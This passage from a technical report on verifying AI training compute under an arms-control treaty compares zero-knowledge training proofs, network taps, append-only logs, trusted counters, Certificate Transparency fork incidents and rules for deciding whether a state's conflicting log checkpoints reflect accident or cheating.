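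### Proving a run without opening it

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also put taps on the network, but they would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs. Earlier proof methods were far too slow for large models. Baker and colleagues had estimated that they would add about 500,000 times as much computing as the training used. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in 2026 that their method would add 2 to 10 percent to the trainer's costs, or 2 to 10 million dollars on a 100-million-dollar run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Their method avoids most of the extra computing by proving only a random sample of each challenged step.

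1. Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random seed. The trainer publishes one hash that covers a description of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the committed description.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. The trainer links the resulting roots into a chain on a public ledger. Taps hash the traffic between machines.
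4. After the last step, the auditor signs the end of the chain and only then opens the seed.
5. The seed selects which steps, layers and values to check. The trainer repeats the chosen steps on its own chips and proves that the sampled values match both the chain and the taps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the order of these events "load-bearing", because a trainer that knew the seed earlier could put every false step outside the sample. They add up the chances of the different ways a false run could pass. In their working example, with 1,000 sampled steps and 1 percent of steps false, the largest is the 4.3-in-100,000 chance that the sample misses every false step. A sample of that size would miss a single false step in a run of a million steps 99.9 percent of the time.

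The other terms in the error bound cover broken commitments, missed values within a step, false proofs that pass, a leaked or altered seed, and a forged auditor signature. No term covers a ledger shown in two versions, because the protocol has one auditor, whose signature fixes one chain. If B and C each acted as auditor, State A could run the protocol twice and get each to sign a different chain, and the error bound would hold for both runs.

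| | Cankaya | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the taps hash | Traffic between a group of chips and the outside | Traffic between machines inside the training cluster |
| Where the hashes go | To State A and the verifier over a split fibre | To a public ledger |
| Who repeats the work | Three parties' computers in a sealed room | The trainer, which then proves the result |
| What rules out a second version | The splitter, for two parties | The assumption that everybody reads the same ledger |
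| Time to a working system | Aims for weeks or months, with existing parts | About 36 months to a proof of concept |

The proofs can also enforce a limit on computing. The trainer sets the maximum before the run starts, and each step's proof includes a running total that may not exceed it. State A could use this feature honestly for two runs of 8 units each, showing B the run at X and C the run at Y. Each total would stay below the treaty's yearly cap of 10 units, but no proof would add the two runs together.

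Taps don't fully solve the problem either. In the basic version, the tap computes its hashes with a secret key so that an auditor can't identify the traffic by guessing. If the trainer also has that key, it could compute valid hashes for invented traffic, so the partners would need to receive the tap's hashes by a route the trainer doesn't control. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did not analyze collusion between tap and trainer. They also listed training across several sites as an open problem, including how to keep the commitments from different taps consistent.

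The scheme would leave other gaps in a treaty. It covers only the first large phase of training, and only for models of a conventional design. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass (the half of each training step that works out how to adjust the weights) for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. The proposal calls producing such a proof its riskiest milestone.

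### Tying every result to one root

Partners can fix much of this without new hardware. As a first step, every audit report and proof should include the root and size of the log it concerns. If B and C each report that they checked 400 entries and found no fault, an agency with only that information would record two successful audits. If the reports also gave different roots for a log of the same size, the agency would have evidence of a split view.

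In a zero-knowledge proof, the root has to be part of the statement that the state proves. If State A only sent the root alongside the proof, it could attach C's root to a proof about B's log. Adding the root to the output of Cankaya's sealed room would be safe for State A, because it would know the root's value before the challenge and could check that nobody had hidden a message in it.

The partners should also draw audit samples only after the same checkpoint is final for all of them. They could generate the sampling seed from that checkpoint and random numbers that State A can't predict.

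1. B and C each publish the hash of a secret random number.
2. State A signs the checkpoint, and the witnesses cosign it.
3. B and C reveal their numbers and check them against the published hashes.
4. Everybody hashes the root, the size and both numbers together to get the seed, which selects the entries to audit.

C also checks that a quorum of cosignatures is timestamped before the reveal. In the June example, State A would have failed this check, because it couldn't have obtained a quorum for a tree that it built after the draw.

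This procedure has a weakness at step 3. If B is State A's ally, it can wait for C's number, work out the sample and refuse to reveal its number if the sample looks bad for State A. If the partners then proceed with C's number alone, State A gets two chances at a favourable sample, which roughly doubles a small chance of escape. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow a public beacon in some versions of their scheme, a source of random values that nobody can predict and everybody can check afterwards. With a beacon, B would have nothing to withhold.

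How soon the partners can draw depends on how they protect the log.

| Defence against split views | Earliest safe moment for the draw |
|---|---|
| Consistency proofs only | Never, with more than one partner |
| Partners compare checkpoints | After every partner has compared its checkpoint with the others |
| Witnesses | When a quorum has cosigned |
| Anchoring through Catena | After about six Bitcoin blocks, or one hour |

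A single root should cover all the sites. Otherwise State A could run a separate log for each data centre, have witnesses cosign them all, and still give B and C different lists of which logs exist. The treaty could assign each site a fixed position in a small tree above the site logs. With 16 sites, this would add four hashes (128 bytes) to every inclusion proof. A site without an outside connection could send its root by courier before the monthly deadline, and a missing root would leave a visible gap.

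Once B and C agree on a root over all sites, State A has to give a single figure for X and a single figure for Y. At least 60 false entries are then for sites that a partner can enter, and the formula 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ works as intended.

### Counters that sign each position once

Attested append-only memory (A2M), a 2007 hardware design, is a small trusted device that stores a numbered list. Anyone can add a value at the next free position and ask the device for a signed statement of what any position holds. The device never changes a filled position, so it can't give two readers different values for the same position.

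TrInc (short for "trusted incrementer"), a 2009 design, needs only a counter and a secret key. Its designers built a version on a smart card. State A would send the device the hash of a new checkpoint and a higher counter value. The device would sign the old value, the new value and the hash together, then advance its counter to the new value. It would never link that value to another hash.

Readers still have to check the counter values. State A could have the device sign B's root at 6 and C's root at 7, and each partner would receive one genuine signature. C would notice if it demanded an unbroken series, because the signature for 6 contains B's root. The treaty could simplify this check by tying the counter to the calendar, so that June's checkpoint must have the number 6. It would also have to list the device's public key, since State A could otherwise fork the log by using two devices.

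Counters would reduce the number of witnesses that a treaty needs. If each witness signed through one, a dishonest witness could no longer cosign both branches of a fork, so any two quorums would need to share only one witness, honest or not. With 12 witnesses, five of them State A's allies, a quorum of 7 would rule out a fork, and the seven independent witnesses could fill it without the allies. Without counters, protecting against the same five allies would require 16 witnesses and a quorum of 11.

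All of this depends on trusting the device, and its maker could have built in a second key or a way to reset the counter. Cankaya points out that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Cankaya also notes that arms-control specialists tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A counter is about as simple as a useful chip can be, so it is a better candidate than a processor. State A would also hold the device and could spend years trying to extract the key. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rank network cards that sign with a built-in key below taps that the auditor owns, because the cards are weaker against an attacker who can alter firmware or the supply chain.

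The partners could avoid trusting any one maker by requiring three counters, one made by each of States A, B and C, to sign every checkpoint. State C would then be safe as long as its own counter worked. If any counter broke, the log would stop until the partners replaced it, and the replacement would have to start from the last checkpoint that all three had signed. State A shouldn't have access to the spares, because an unused spare could sign a second history from the beginning.

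## What does proof of a split view establish, and who gets blamed?

If B and C find that State A signed two different roots for the same log size, State A can still call it an accident. Operators of web certificate logs have given that explanation, and Chrome's engineers accepted it. Brorsson and colleagues cite three split views found in those logs, and the stated cause of each was a mistake.

### Three accidental forks

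In *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, Sleevi (2016) announced for Chrome that its monitoring had found a log showing two conflicting views of its tree at different times. Izenpe, the certificate authority that ran the log, had used the same signing key for its production log and a test log.

Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported that a log run by the security company Venafi could not link its checkpoint for 90,161 entries to its checkpoint for 90,167. Ayer's monitor also had a different certificate on file for the last of the 90,161 entries. Venafi explained that Amazon's storage service had failed that day, so the log kept growing without backups, and a replacement server then loaded an old backup. That server signed a root for 90,161 entries nearly four hours after Venafi had signed one for 90,167. Nine monitors received the bad checkpoint in the roughly two minutes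 before Venafi stopped the server.

Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, found that a log had signed a root for 228,935 entries that did not match the root he computed from those entries. Kurt Roeckx, who kept his own collection of checkpoints, showed that the log had passed that size two weeks earlier. He also found that it had signed the bad root within a third of a second of a correct root for 454,600 entries. The company, TrustAsia, had built a test cluster by copying its production system, then mistakenly connected a test machine to the original. Some of the real log's data went into the test database, and the software didn't reject it because the copied trees had the same identification numbers as the originals.

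| Log | First public report | Time since the bad checkpoint | What Chrome did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izenpe | Sleevi, May 2016 | Unknown | Stopped counting the log for certificates issued from 30 May 2016 |
| Venafi | Ayer, February 2017 | About 1 hour 40 minutes | Stopped counting anything logged after the last good checkpoint |
| Trust Asia 2020 and 2021 | Ayer, November 2020 | About 2 hours 50 minutes | Retired both logs and invited the company to apply for a new 2021 log |

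Venafi's case caused an argument about whether to forgive the fault. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of certificate logs, opposed dropping the log if Venafi could show that every certificate in the bad tree was also in the repaired one. Sleevi replied that the log could have promised to include other certificates in between and then left them out. Ayer pointed out that an operator can't take back a signature, so monitoring software would raise an alarm whenever it encountered the bad checkpoint. Venafi then said it had made no such promises in that time, and that the repaired tree was identical to the one it had signed before the fault. Chrome dropped the log anyway. In *Upcoming Log Removal*, Sleevi (2017) praised Venafi's openness and put the number of affected certificates below 2,000.

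Forks account for a small share of Certificate Transparency log failures. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Four involved inconsistent checkpoints, and all four were fatal to the log. He traced most of the 23 to the way logs store or merge entries, two to cosmic rays and one to a security compromise.

*Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that Chrome retired DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log because one bit had flipped in the hash of an entry. Repairing the log would have required finding data that hashes to the damaged value, which is infeasible. Chrome also retired the Yeti 2025 log in July 2025, after what Ibarra Lopez (2025) called unrecoverable errors in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*.

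The case that looks most like concealment involved unlogged certificates rather than a fork. O'Brien (2018), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, reported that the certificate authority StartCom had failed to log certificates it had promised to log. StartCom had apparently logged some of them again months later, and had disclosed neither the failure nor the repair.

### What an attack would look like

The two forks that Ayer reported were detected within three hours because the operators weren't hiding them. Venafi's server gave the bad checkpoint to anyone who asked, including monitors that check every new checkpoint against earlier ones. State A would give each version to only one partner, by appointment, so the short detection times are weak evidence of how long a deliberate fork would last. None of the known cases was an attack, but attacks may have gone undetected.

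The cases are more useful as a picture of what an accident looks like.

| | The forks Ayer reported | State A's fork over sites X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the conflicting checkpoint | Anyone who asks at that moment | The partner it was written for |
| Whether a reader's next consistency proof is valid | No | Yes, for every reader |
| How the contents differ | Entries missing, or in a different order | Two figures for the same site and year |
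| Whether the operator benefits | No | Yes, from both versions |

State A has to keep two trees and answer each partner from the right one for months, which a faulty backup would not do. This isn't conclusive, because an operator that reused its key on a test server, as Izenpe did, could maintain two consistent trees by mistake. But a test log would normally hold test data, not a plausible second account of site Y.

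### What two signatures prove

Two incompatible checkpoints under one public key prove that someone with the secret key signed both, but not which history is true. In the example, neither history is true, because each partner's log understates a different site. In Venafi's case, one version was right and the other came from an old backup. The proof has the same form in both cases and doesn't show what the operator hid or whether anyone meant to hide it.

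If each checkpoint also has a quorum of cosignatures, the proof incriminates some of the witnesses. With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, at least four must have signed both versions, and their signatures identify them. State A could hardly blame a faulty backup, since at least four witnesses would have had to fail at the same time. This reasoning is weaker if the witnesses all run the same software.

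Witnesses would also stop most accidents from becoming split views. A witness that had cosigned Venafi's checkpoint for 90,167 entries would have refused the later one for 90,161, and an inspector who required cosignatures from a quorum of witnesses would not have accepted it. A treaty could therefore classify a conflicting checkpoint without a quorum as a technical incident and one with a quorum as grounds for a full investigation.

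### Could the partners have framed the operator?

State A might reply that B and C forged the evidence. The property that rules this out is non-frameability, which *Fortress* names as one of its two security guarantees. It means that nobody can make an honest operator look guilty, even if all its readers conspire against it. If Judge is the public test that decides whether evidence is valid, then for any conspirators with realistic computing power

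Pr[Judge accepts evidence against an operator that followed the rules] ≈ 0.

Judge accepts a pair of checkpoints if both signatures are valid under the operator's key, the log sizes match and the roots differ. An operator that follows the rules signs only one root for each size, so conspirators could frame it only by forging at least one signature, which is infeasible without the secret key.

The test has to compare roots, not signatures. Roeckx's list for TrustAsia contains pairs of checkpoints with the same date, size and root but different signatures. These pairs are harmless, since some signature methods add fresh random numbers each time, but a test that compared signatures could flag them as contradictions. The test also has to exclude failed consistency proofs, which carry no signature.

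Non-frameability protects operators that follow the rules, but an operator can break them in good faith. Venafi and TrustAsia really did sign incompatible roots, so both would correctly fail the test. Treitz similarly blames parties for departing from the protocol and treats punishment as a separate matter. A treaty that treats proof of a split view as a violation therefore makes accidents punishable, whether or not its drafters intended that.

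### The stolen-key defence

State A could admit that its key signed both checkpoints but say that a thief used it. Certificate logs have had one publicised scare about a stolen key. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, announced that attackers might have obtained a DigiCert log's signing key through newly disclosed flaws in the software that managed its servers. O'Brien explained that Chrome treats nearly every incident as intentional because it can't distinguish intentional misbehaviour from accidents. Chrome retired the log without establishing whether anyone had misused the key.

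B and C can't disprove that State A's signing key was stolen, but they may be able to show that a theft doesn't explain the evidence. State A's officials gave C its checkpoint during a visit, and State A's server then answered C's requests from the same branch. C may also have entries that State A opened, including salts and site records that someone with only the signing key could not have known.

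An outsider would have only C's word for how the checkpoint arrived, so State A's officials should sign a paper record of each handover, with the root written on it. The record also protects State A, because if B stole the key and signed a false checkpoint, B would have no matching handover record.

After a theft, the partners need to know which checkpoints they can rely on. DigiCert's log stopped accepting certificates about a day after the compromise, and a participant in the discussion asked why Chrome would still accept timestamps from that day. O'Brien replied that an earlier cut-off would have broken valid certificates without protecting anybody, because each certificate also relied on another log. A treaty log has no second log as a backup, so the partners would have to return to the last checkpoint that a quorum cosigned before the earliest time the theft could have happened, and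 re-check every entry after it.

### Excusing every fault or punishing every fault

Cankaya describes the same difficulty for AI verification in general. When a hash fails to verify, inspectors can't tell from the failure whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray or a bug in their own software. Deterrence weakens if a cheat knows that partners will accept malfunction as an excuse, but if partners treat every bug as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

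With a three in four chance of detection, a penalty of four thirds of the gain was enough to deter State A. If the partners accept the excuse half the time, the penalty must be twice as large. But treating every fork as cheating would punish accidents too. As a rough example, suppose 20 states each keep a log, and each log has a 2 percent chance per year of forking by accident. The chance of at least one accidental fork is 33 percent in a year and 87 percent over five years, so a treaty that treated each one as cheating would probably lead to an unjustified crisis within its first few years.

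Punishing every fork has drawbacks even for Chrome, which can turn to other logs, because distrusting a log disrupts its operator and everyone who depends on it (Let's Encrypt, 2025). Treaty partners can't replace State A's log, but like Chrome, they can act before anyone has determined whether a fork was intentional.

A treaty could require the same technical steps after every proven fork, whatever the cause. State A would have to replace its key, restart from the last checkpoint that everyone shares, and open the disputed entries. Political penalties would wait for the investigation. Claiming that a fault caused the fork would then gain State A little, because the opened entries would show 8 units at Y in one branch and 1 in the other.

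### Rules to settle before the first incident

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The parties would also agree on a procedure for disclosing more information, step by step, until they can attribute an anomaly to error or malice. Cankaya leaves the details open, but the history of certificate logs suggests some of them.

Rules for key custody could prevent the mistakes behind all three forks. The treaty could forbid State A to use its log key on any test system, or to build a test system from a copy of the log. The device that holds the key should store the last checkpoint it signed and refuse to sign any checkpoint that does not extend it, a rule that would have blocked Venafi's smaller tree. State A would also have to report a suspected key theft within a fixed time, and could not use it as an excuse if it reported the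 theft only after B and C had compared checkpoints.

Operators can explain an incident quickly. Venafi posted its account about 30 hours after Ayer's report, and TrustAsia took about two and a half days, so a three-day deadline for a first account seems realistic. State A should have to update that account, because early explanations can miss things. *Oak 2022*, a report on wrong entry dates in a Let's Encrypt log, traced them to a database migration that had caused an earlier incident.

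Partners should also check the operator's account against signed evidence. TrustAsia wrote that the misconnected machine went online at about 21:40 China time, but the bad checkpoint is dated 20:21. The company said its time was approximate, and nobody in the public discussion asked about the 79-minute gap. Under a treaty, a gap like that would be worth asking about.

The deadline for producing a consistency proof has to allow for genuine outages. Computing the proof takes seconds, but Ayer's tally includes five outages that lasted several days. A week would cover most of them, and if the server was still down, State A could deliver the full list of entry hashes on a disk. After that, the partners would treat silence as a refusal.

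Chrome's routine is a reasonable model for the first day of a dispute. Google says its engineers aim to respond within 24 hours, check whether their own monitoring is at fault, and may then contact the operator and discuss the case publicly. A treaty version could escalate beyond this in stages.

1. B and C rule out errors in their own software, then send both signed checkpoints to every partner at the same time.
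2. State A hands over the entry hashes behind each checkpoint. The partners recompute both roots and find the entries that differ.
3. State A opens those entries to an international agency and supplies the salts.
4. The agency inspects the sites concerned and compares the hashes stored on the chips with both versions.
5. If the cause is still unclear, the agency re-runs the disputed work in a trusted cluster.

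Laurie's proposal for Venafi would help at step 3. If everything in the abandoned branch also appears in the repaired log, a fault is the likely explanation. If the branches give different figures for the same site and year, State A has to explain why it wrote both. Sleevi's objection applies here too, so the agency should also collect any receipts inspectors hold for entries that appear in neither branch.

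State A could stall the process at step 3 by claiming that the fault destroyed the salts. The treaty could discourage this by counting an entry that State A cannot open as the most computing the site could have done in that period. If the chips at Y could do 12 units a year, a lost entry for Y would count as 12, which is already over the cap of 10.

A state might also plead accident more than once. If a log has a 2 percent chance of an accidental fork per year, and accidents are independent, it has about a 0.4 percent chance of two or more in five years. But accidents may not be independent. Venafi reported that another such outage on 13 March 2017, two weeks after the first, had caused similar problems. The partners could allow State A a fixed period to repair the cause of a first fork and treat any fork after that period as a breach.
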